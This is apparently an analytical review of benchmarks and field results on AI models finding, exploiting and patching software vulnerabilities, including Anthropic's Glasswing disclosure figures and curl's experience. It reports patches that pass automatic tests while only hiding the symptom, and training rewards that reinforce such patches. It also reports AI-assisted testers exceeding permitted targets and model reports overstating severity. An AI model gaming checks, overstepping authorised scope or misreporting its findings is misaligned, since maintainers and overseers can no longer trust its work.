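A model scores 50% on a test when the test's difficulty equals the model's capability. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. Its capability is 2.2 above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard test's. If model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is 2.2 higher than A's, and its expected score on the easy test is about 99%. Scores from models that have taken several tests put those tests on one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken only some of them.

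The example also shows how easy tests hide progress. Models A and B are 40 points apart on the hard test but only nine on the easy one. Some people argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored close to the maximum on older tests. Others relied on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview refers to the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

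The best models had improved at a roughly steady rate on the index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached its level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Both models were probably ahead of the trend, but how far apart they were is much less certain.

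Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's networks and Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which uses smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). AISI tested the model independently, while Anthropic ran it on the other three. The tests also allow different numbers of attempts, from one to 16. Estimating each test's difficulty can correct for some of that difference, but the tests still measure different skills. Only one test in the index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, explicitly covers a defensive skill, writing rules to detect attacks. The index therefore mainly measures exploit building and related attack skills, though defenders can use the same skills to check how serious a flaw is.

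### The newest scores

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, by autumn 2026 the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym it scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%. If only about 65% of ExploitGym's flaws allow code execution, the model exploited roughly two thirds of those that do. OpenAI judged that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in the company's safety framework.

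Machine Heart reports OpenAI's ExploitGym score for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, almost twice the 13.4% (120 successes out of 898) reported by Wang and colleagues, presumably because the set-up or the time allowed was different. The rise from 25.95% to 42.4% over two generations of OpenAI models is therefore a fairer measure of progress than a comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the published May results.

The perfect score on ExploitBench also overstates what the model can do with a fresh patch. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. The old flaws are public, and some have published exploits, so the model may have learned about them in training. The newer flaws may also be harder. The 39% figure is more relevant to an attacker trying to use a patch before others install it, and it's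 still high for a browser component that specialists have hardened for years.

Anthropic's newer models show that skill at finding flaws and skill at exploiting them do not always improve together. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests.

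OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the scores above are for slightly older models and may understate current ability. Public scores may also become less informative. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the most advanced models.

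### Tests that include discovery

In June, Epoch AI found no test of discovering flaws in source code on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. Such tests are hard to build because a reported flaw that is not on the examiners' list may be a false positive or a real flaw that nobody had noticed. Epoch AI therefore looked at counts of published flaws, but those also rise when people spend more on searching.

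The exploitation tests also produced some accidental evidence that agents can find flaws. In 2025, work on CyberGym led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, even though the best agents could reproduce only a fifth of the known flaws. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 gained control 90 times through a flaw other than the one supplied, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Some of the flaws may have been public already, but the agents found others by searching the code themselves.

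*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which appeared the same month as Epoch AI's analysis, was a more direct test. It gave agents the code of open-source projects containing 920 past flaws, without descriptions of the flaws or inputs that would trigger them. The agent had to find a flaw, crash the program with it and write a patch. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and $10, except for one set of Claude Opus 4.6 runs without the cost limit.

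| Model | Crashed the program | Found and fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 26.2% |

The gap between the columns is large because a program can contain several flaws, any of which can cause a crash. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so the first column is closer to the attacker's chance of finding a starting point, although many crashes never become exploits. The second column is more relevant to defenders, who want to find every flaw.

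In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides begins to favour the defender only when each finds half the flaws. A single cheap run finds a particular flaw about a fifth of the time, well below half. But an agent in this test could stop after its first flaw, and Shi and colleagues point out that asking for as many as possible would raise the chance of finding the intended one. Removing the $10 spending limit raised the share of programs that Claude Opus 4.6 crashed from two fifths to two thirds.

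CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and automatic tools can confirm these errors by detecting a crash. Google's fuzzing service had already found the intended flaws, so the results are limited evidence of how models perform on the kinds of flaw that fuzzers tend to miss. Memorisation does not seem to explain the scores, as Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between scores on flaws published before and after a model's training data ended. However, an earlier OpenAI model did score 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones.

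Stronger models do better on a similar private test from Anthropic, which also uses projects from Google's fuzzing service and includes both discovery and exploitation. Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, according to Epoch AI. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Mythos Preview is small compared with the gains on exploitation tests, which fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. On SCONE-bench, where agents have to both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 recent contracts within eight attempts each, so this set can't be used to measure further improvement.

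FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, still has plenty of room. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some tasks require a new discovery, while others allow a known flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

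Both models did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what is hard for AI. FrontierCyber gives a model zero whether it fails to find a flaw or fails to exploit it, so CyberGym-E2E is the better public measure of discovery. FrontierCyber is the better indication that current models often cannot find and exploit flaws in difficult real systems.

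### Trials of people with and without AI

None of the tests so far measures uplift, because they have no comparison group of people working without AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of this work, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with an AI agent and the other to work without any language model. Everyone had eight hours, the same standard security tools and an identical copy of a laboratory network. The agent used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused authorised security work. They also ran the agent once on its own.

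| Result | With AI | Without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

People with AI made almost three times as many findings as those without it, and in 18 of the 20 pairs the person with AI had more findings and a higher score. 65% of people with AI got into the internal network, compared with 15% of those without. People with AI also found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses, compared with 4.1 for those without.

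The agent working alone (last column) scored higher than the average person who used it, but it never got into the internal network. Human judgement seems to have mattered most for getting deeper into the network, although one solo run is weak evidence. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI. People working without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them serious.

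Staying within the permitted limits matters mainly to legitimate testers, who can damage other people's systems by exceeding them. People with AI went out of bounds 505 times, compared with eight for the other group, and four participants accounted for most of the total. Criminals would not care about permission, but the extra activity might still concern them because it makes an intruder easier to notice.

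Yu and colleagues measured how much AI helps in attacking a network, not in finding unknown flaws in source code or building an exploit from a patch. A trial of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code, comes a little closer to those tasks. Attackers need this skill to study patches for software whose source code is secret. *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, tested 24 novices and 24 experts on two small programs. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to the experts' level, while the experts gained little. The models also gave some false and harmful answers. AI may therefore let more people take the first step from a patch towards an exploit, but the participants only had to understand the programs, not attack them.

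## Controlled tests of confirming and repairing flaws

Researchers have also tested AI systems on defensive work, including checking whether reported flaws are real and writing patches. Repair scores depend heavily on how testers decide whether a flaw is fixed. A high score can mean that the systems fixed most of the flaws, or only that they blocked the attacks the testers already knew about.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

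DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for six days without human help on 54 million lines of open-source code. The organisers had planted new flaws in the code so that no model could have seen them in training. A patch earned three to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. The programme manager explained in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that plenty of people were already working on finding flaws automatically, and far fewer on repairing them.

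Together, the seven systems found 86% of the planted flaws (54 of 63) and patched 68% (43), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The better-known figures, 77% found and 61% patched, come from the award-day slides, Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They assume 70 planted flaws, but the organisers later found that there had been only 63. Both sets of figures count a flaw as found or patched if at least one system did so. The organisers also checked the patches by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

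Individual systems did less. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, correctly paired a patch with its flaw 34 times, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits' Buttercup, 19 times. These counts may include some real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, because three of the seven systems broke down severely during the final.

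Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. Each successful task cost about $152, but a task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw existed, an assessment of a warning, or a bundle of related findings, so this is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. The $8,300 includes the cost of searching for flaws and of several systems doing the same work.

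By DARPA's count, the systems also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. All 11 were in Java programs, and the six found in C programs went unpatched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

### Detecting, exploiting and patching the same flaws

In the Challenge, a system usually had to find a flaw before it could patch it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested finding, exploiting and patching separately, on 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Agents looking for a flaw got no hints, while those exploiting or patching one got a description of it. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

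| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with the model o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Simple custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Simple custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

Detection was by far the hardest task for these 2025 models, partly because they had no description to work from. Codex and Claude Code, which are designed for programming, were much better at patching than at exploiting. The custom agents were about equally good at both. o3's patching score rose from 35% to 90% when it ran in Codex, so the advantage for defence may come largely from better tools for editing code. Codex with o3 also refused to continue 14% of the time, which may have lowered its exploitation score.

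Shi and colleagues point out that the sample is small. The patching scores may also be too high, because a patch counted as a success if the supplied attack failed and the software still passed its checks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch may leave part of the flaw in place or break something the checks do not cover.

### How to judge a repair

A thorough assessment of a patch has three parts. Testers repeat the known attack, which should now fail, and run the program's existing tests, which should still pass. Then someone who understands the code decides whether the patch removes the cause of the flaw. This last step is usually reliable but takes too much work to keep up with today's backlogs, according to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026).

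The fictional image library shows why the review matters. Suppose each image file lists its colours, and the library sets aside memory for 256. A malformed file lists 300, which crashes the library when it makes a thumbnail. An AI agent changes the thumbnail code to reject files with more than 256 colours. The malformed file no longer crashes the thumbnail code, and the existing tests pass because they use only normal images. But the printing code reads the same list without any check, so printing the file still triggers the flaw. A reviewer would ask for the check to go where the library first reads the list, which protects both thumbnails and printing.

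A patch can also block valid files. If the agent made the library reject every file with a colour list, the attack would no longer work, and the existing tests might still pass if none of them used such a file. But users could no longer open many of their pictures.

Three research teams have measured how often patches pass the basic checks but fail a stricter one. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two AI agents the Challenge's planted flaws, with working demonstrations, and had two experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used 112 past flaws and the tests that the software's developers added when they fixed them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tried many variants of the known attack on each patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly patched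 version.

| Patches | Stricter check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the Challenge's flaws | Expert review | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval, part of Atlantis, on the same flaws | Expert review | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on 112 past flaws | Developers' own tests | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on PatchBench | Attack variants and comparison of behaviour | 39% |

The two best systems in the Challenge did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. About 12% of security patches written by people are also defective, according to research cited in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025). Of all the patches, 7% do not fully remove the flaw and 5% introduce a new one.

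Some patches fail because they break the program's normal behaviour, without leaving a way in for attackers. Le and colleagues describe a patch for the programming language PHP that prevents a crash by rejecting certain mixtures of numbers and text, including some that PHP is supposed to accept. In PatchBench, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the known crash in 97% of tasks and every variant in 82%, but it stopped every variant and preserved normal behaviour in only 59%. More of its failures therefore came from changed behaviour than from remaining crashes. PatchBench is harder than a random sample of flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes.

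Even the strict checks miss some mistakes. Shen and colleagues read the patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex left part of the flaw's cause in place.

### Repair scores in 2026

Agents can also score well by reproducing a published fix from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97% of tasks on an older test, but Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' own. For PatchBench, they moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code. Near-copies of the developers' patches then almost disappeared.

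PatchBench also shows that a general-purpose agent can now repair more flaws than the Challenge's three best systems. Shen and colleagues reran those systems with 2026 models. Codex repaired 59% of the flaws, compared with 48% for Atlantis, 43% for Buttercup and 30% for the third-placed RoboDuck. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task added only about two percentage points. For 67 of the 213 flaws, none of the 11 agents tested produced a successful repair.

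The newest results, from *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), cover finding flaws as well as repairing them. The benchmark's 250 tasks use real open-source projects in eight programming languages, with newly inserted flaws of 185 types. Agents get the code and a description of the likely threats, but they aren't told what the flaw is or how many places it affects. They have an hour to find and fix it. Automatic tests, which the researchers refined by hand to catch incomplete repairs, then check that attacks fail and that the software still works.

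| Model | Repaired on one attempt | Repaired in at least one of four | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

DeepSeek's open-weight model solved almost as many tasks as the leading models at a small fraction of the price, so a volunteer project could afford to run it often. The scores for four attempts are harder to achieve in practice, because a maintainer with four different patches has no hidden test to show which one is right.

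These scores don't show how much repair has improved since PatchBench, because the flaws, the languages and most of the models are different. Repair is also the least measured part of the field, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI has achieved on real software. The review includes a figure from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, where only 0.53% of fixes were later withdrawn. That figure leaves out faulty fixes that nobody has noticed.

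### Whether attack is easier to automate

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attacking "self-certifying", because a working exploit proves that the attack succeeded. An agent can therefore test an exploit on a copy of the target, check the result and try again without human review. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one working exploit, and the agent can tell which attempts worked.

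A repair is harder to test than an exploit. A single input that gets through shows that an exploit works, but a fix is complete only if no malicious input gets through and every legitimate input still works, and nobody can test all possible inputs. A maintainer with 20 generated patches instead of one therefore still doesn't know which are right.

The same difference affects training when companies reward models for results that pass an automatic test. A working exploit deserves its reward, but a patch that merely hides the symptom can be rewarded too, and the model then learns to write more patches like it. Le and colleagues warn of this problem. In their tests, newer Claude models improved, but slowly. The share of attack-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests fell from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 33% with Opus 4.7.

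However, a task that is harder to check isn't necessarily harder to do. If a third of the Codex and o3 patches counted as correct on BountyBench were actually wrong, the patching score would fall from 90% to 60%, still above the 47.5% for exploitation. Attackers can't always check their work easily either, because a real machine may have protections and alarms that their test copy lacks.

Defenders, like attackers, can use a working demonstration of a flaw. A safe one, such as a file that crashes a test copy of the program, lets a maintainer confirm a report without trusting the person or model that sent it, and then test the patch. On PatchBench, Shen and colleagues automatically generated dozens of variants of a typical demonstration. These exposed many of the bad patches before anyone checked the program's other behaviour. In the Challenge, the teams with more accurate patches generally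 tested them against several demonstrations, searched for new crashes after patching, or had a model review its own work.

Demonstrations also help agents write patches, but mainly if the agent can read them. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 demonstrations written as short programs in the language Go, the share of patches that stopped the attack rose from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. For C and C++ programs, where the demonstrations were mostly raw data files, neither figure changed.

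Demonstrations are less useful for rejecting false reports, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that it isn't there. The Challenge tested this with 13 static-analysis warnings, eight real and five false. Three teams relied mainly on matching warnings to demonstrations, so they could confirm warnings but not reject them. Two of these teams made no mistakes but judged only eight warnings between them, while the third, Team Atlanta, confirmed two false ones. Two other teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement, which let them assess all 13 warnings. One got ten right and the other nine, hardly better than the eight they would have got by calling every warning real.

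Models may be better at reviewing patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which a model's verdicts on patches agreed with careful human reading 85% of the time. If a third of the patches that passed the basic checks were wrong, and the model judged right and wrong patches equally well, about 8% of the patches it accepted would be wrong, but it would also reject 15% of the good ones. A maintainer who wanted greater certainty would still have to read the code.

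### From a passing patch to a release

All these tests end when a patch passes or fails, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept it. The maintainer may want a different design, or may not want to look after the extra code for years. The developers' tests that Le and colleagues used reflect some of these preferences, but only for flaws for which the developers had written one.

A patch also has to work with software outside the project. The image library's own tests cannot cover every phone and medical device that uses it, and some of those products depend on old versions of the library. Someone has to adapt the patch to each old version, which is called backporting. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool's patches stopped the attack and passed the developers' test in 36 of 45 cases. Only those 45 of the 634 cases had everything needed for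 this check, including a working demonstration of the attack and a usable test.

The maintainers then have to prepare the release, write the public notice and agree on a date with the person who reported the flaw. In the example, the image library's maintainers took 41 days from confirming the flaw to releasing the patch. An AI system that writes a patch in 45 minutes shortens only the time they would have spent writing the patch themselves.

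## Results of large AI bug-finding campaigns

Published counts from campaigns on real software show how many AI findings are confirmed, reported to maintainers and patched. The best documented campaign is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners that build widely used software got early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code, and Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Only the open-source work has a detailed public record. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

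### From findings to patches in open-source code

By 22 May the open-source search had produced 23,019 findings, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). At this stage a finding is only a suspected vulnerability, based on either a crash or the model's hypothesis that some code is vulnerable. The model rated 6,202 of the findings as high or critical in severity.

Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 findings. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be high or critical. This estimate holds only if the 4,450 unassessed findings are as likely to be high or critical as the assessed ones.

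Anthropic also estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. These 530 only partly overlap with the 1,094. Some maintainers asked for all findings at once, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 without any outside check. The 530 include 175 of these, which only the model had rated high or critical. The other 355 or so had some human confirmation. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, which brings the confirmed total to about 1,182, more than the 1,094. One possible reason is that reviewers sometimes raised a rating. A flaw raised from medium to high could count towards the 530 or the 827, but not towards the 1,094, which includes only flaws that the model initially rated high or critical.

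Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most reports were still well within the 90 days that its policy gave maintainers. Second, some maintainers patch without a public notice, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Third, the projects already had too many reports, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can include only flaws that have been patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

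The first of these reasons can be tested against later figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the May totals for flaws of all severities. Anthropic (2026) has since updated its dashboard to 2 November.

| Open-source campaign | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
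| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, the first 1,596 reports were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, 967 would have had no known patch. Some of those 967 were duplicates, false positives or bugs that nobody intends to fix, so the actual shortfall is smaller. But the 90-day period explains much less of the shortfall than it did in May.

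### VulnCheck's reading of the public ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a coded entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. The code lets outsiders verify later that Anthropic had the finding on the stated date, without giving attackers the details in the meantime. When the security firm VulnCheck checked Anthropic's claims against the ledger in June, it found 27 fixed flaws listed there, while Anthropic was claiming 88 public advisories.

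In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared 26,153 findings on the dashboard with 2,736 entries in the ledger, 202 of them marked as fixed, and put the fixed share at 0.8% of all findings. But the ledger showed only about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed, and maintainers cannot patch flaws that nobody has told them about, so the 0.8% mostly reflects how slowly people can check and report what the model finds.

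Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Where the ledger had ratings from both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The model's figure is not typical of the whole campaign, since in May it gave such ratings to only 27% of its findings, and Anthropic put the serious ones first in the queue for review. Still, maintainers agreed with at most 56% of the model's serious ratings. The May reviewers had agreed with 69% of them in the cases they judged real (1,094 of 1,587), so maintainers, who know the software best, may also be stricter. Garrity suspects that the model was asked for a generic rating without a specialist's guidance.

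He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, twice as many as the ledger, and wondered whether an AI had compiled the ledger with too little human review. Anthropic partly explains the difference in its notes. A ledger entry reveals the project and the CVE number only when the disclosure period closes, which in May was usually about 45 days after a patch, so a recently patched flaw may still look unpatched in the ledger.

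The November figures fit this explanation only in part. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger then had 4,866 flaws marked as reported and 217 as fixed. The total of 5,083 is almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087, so the two records seem to cover the same reports and differ only in how many they list as patched. But the 421 flaws that already had patches in early September should have passed the 45-day mark by November, and the ledger still listed only 217 fixed flaws, so something other than the normal delay must be holding entries back.

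VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) accepts the ledger's figures and concludes that maintainers fixed just 15 flaws in two months. Anthropic's own count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period. The ledger lists 217 fixes in total, but VulnCheck's Garrity also found 442 CVEs in public records that credit Anthropic. A CVE does not prove that a patch exists, and some of the 442 may come from outside the campaign, but the ledger probably understates the results. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers produced only 208 patches while the models added almost 12,000 findings.

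Another of VulnCheck's criticisms rests on a misunderstanding. Duplicates in the ledger jumped from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, which Garrity took as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. If someone else already knew of the flaw, the entry counts as withdrawn, and there were only 419 withdrawals in total, for any reason. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived is better evidence of rediscovery. Anthropic acknowledges that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so they still took up maintainers' time.

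Garrity is right to ask what Anthropic's "true positive" rate means. The rate reached 94.2% in November, when outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. The confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because outsiders cannot normally reach the faulty code. The firms give their verdict before the maintainers see the report. They had reviewed only 17% of all findings, prioritizing the serious ones. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

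Checking findings takes so much labour that Anthropic has begun to hand the work to maintainers. In October it said it was still limited by its human capacity to validate findings, and launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and assess the results themselves. Poireault reports that by then Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The dashboard listed 3,225 such reports in November, after the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

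### Owners who scan their own code

Organisations that search their own software don't have to report flaws to outside maintainers and wait for volunteers to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, puts Firefox's security fixes for April at 423, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for almost two thirds of that month's fixes, and other tools and people for the rest.

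Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic's account of these results does not include the rate or the number of bugs Cloudflare fixed.

One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. According to Epoch AI, the company also said that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. It was using both OpenAI's models and Mythos Preview, so its results cannot be credited to either one.

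Code owners can also work this fast with a publicly available model. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning and repair tool that Anthropic sells to companies, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. By the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies repairing their own code. These counts are weak evidence of patch quality, because a company can count a flaw as patched without an outside expert reading the patch.

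The partners' combined total is now far larger than the open-source total. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's October figures of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities at partner organisations between April and July, and another 5,500 from open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

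No outsider can check these numbers, since the partners verified their own findings and reported them in a survey. Partners with more to report may have been more willing to answer, so multiplying by five could overstate the total. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs from all sources worldwide between January and early November, so most of the partners' 129,000 flaws must lie outside the CVE catalogue, for example in internal systems that the public never installs. Fixing flaws in such systems protects the company and its customers, but it gives nobody else a patch. Anthropic, for example, says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

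### What Mythos found in curl

The curl project is an example of AI searching code that people had already searched thoroughly. curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project in May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

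After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one of the five reported vulnerabilities was real, with low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives. Stenberg counts three as false positives, because they described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth as an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities, and nearly all of these were genuine.

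Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and he saw no sign that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. Those tools, chiefly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. But Stenberg acknowledges that they searched first, when there were more easy bugs to find. He also considers all modern AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

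Mythos found one flaw in curl, but others remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium and 14 of low severity, which a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. One of them was 25 years old, so it was already in the code when Mythos searched it. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort of AISLE says that his company found six confirmed zero-days in curl after that scan. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

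That month the project received its first results from OSS Scanner, which Stenberg describes in detail in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Anthropic's automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low.

| curl team's verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

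All five confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity. VulnCheck's article, written before the team had finished, lists six. One of the four wrong reports suggested a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These results help to explain how Anthropic can claim a true positive rate above 90% while maintainers complain. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg likewise found that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in the year.

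The rate for the campaign as a whole is probably higher than 11%, because no outside firm had checked these reports, the model had rated nearly all of them low, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Each report still took time. The suggested patches were sometimes almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote, and he was considering leaving the service if future findings were equally trivial.

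The curl results cannot settle how good Mythos is, because curl is unusual. Its developers have rewritten the average line more than four times, and the program does far less than a browser or an operating system, so it offers attackers fewer ways in. The same model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which is much larger and more complex. Projects that have never had an AI scan will probably get results closer to Firefox's. Stenberg expects such projects to find a huge number of flaws with almost any modern tool.

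### Better models or more spending

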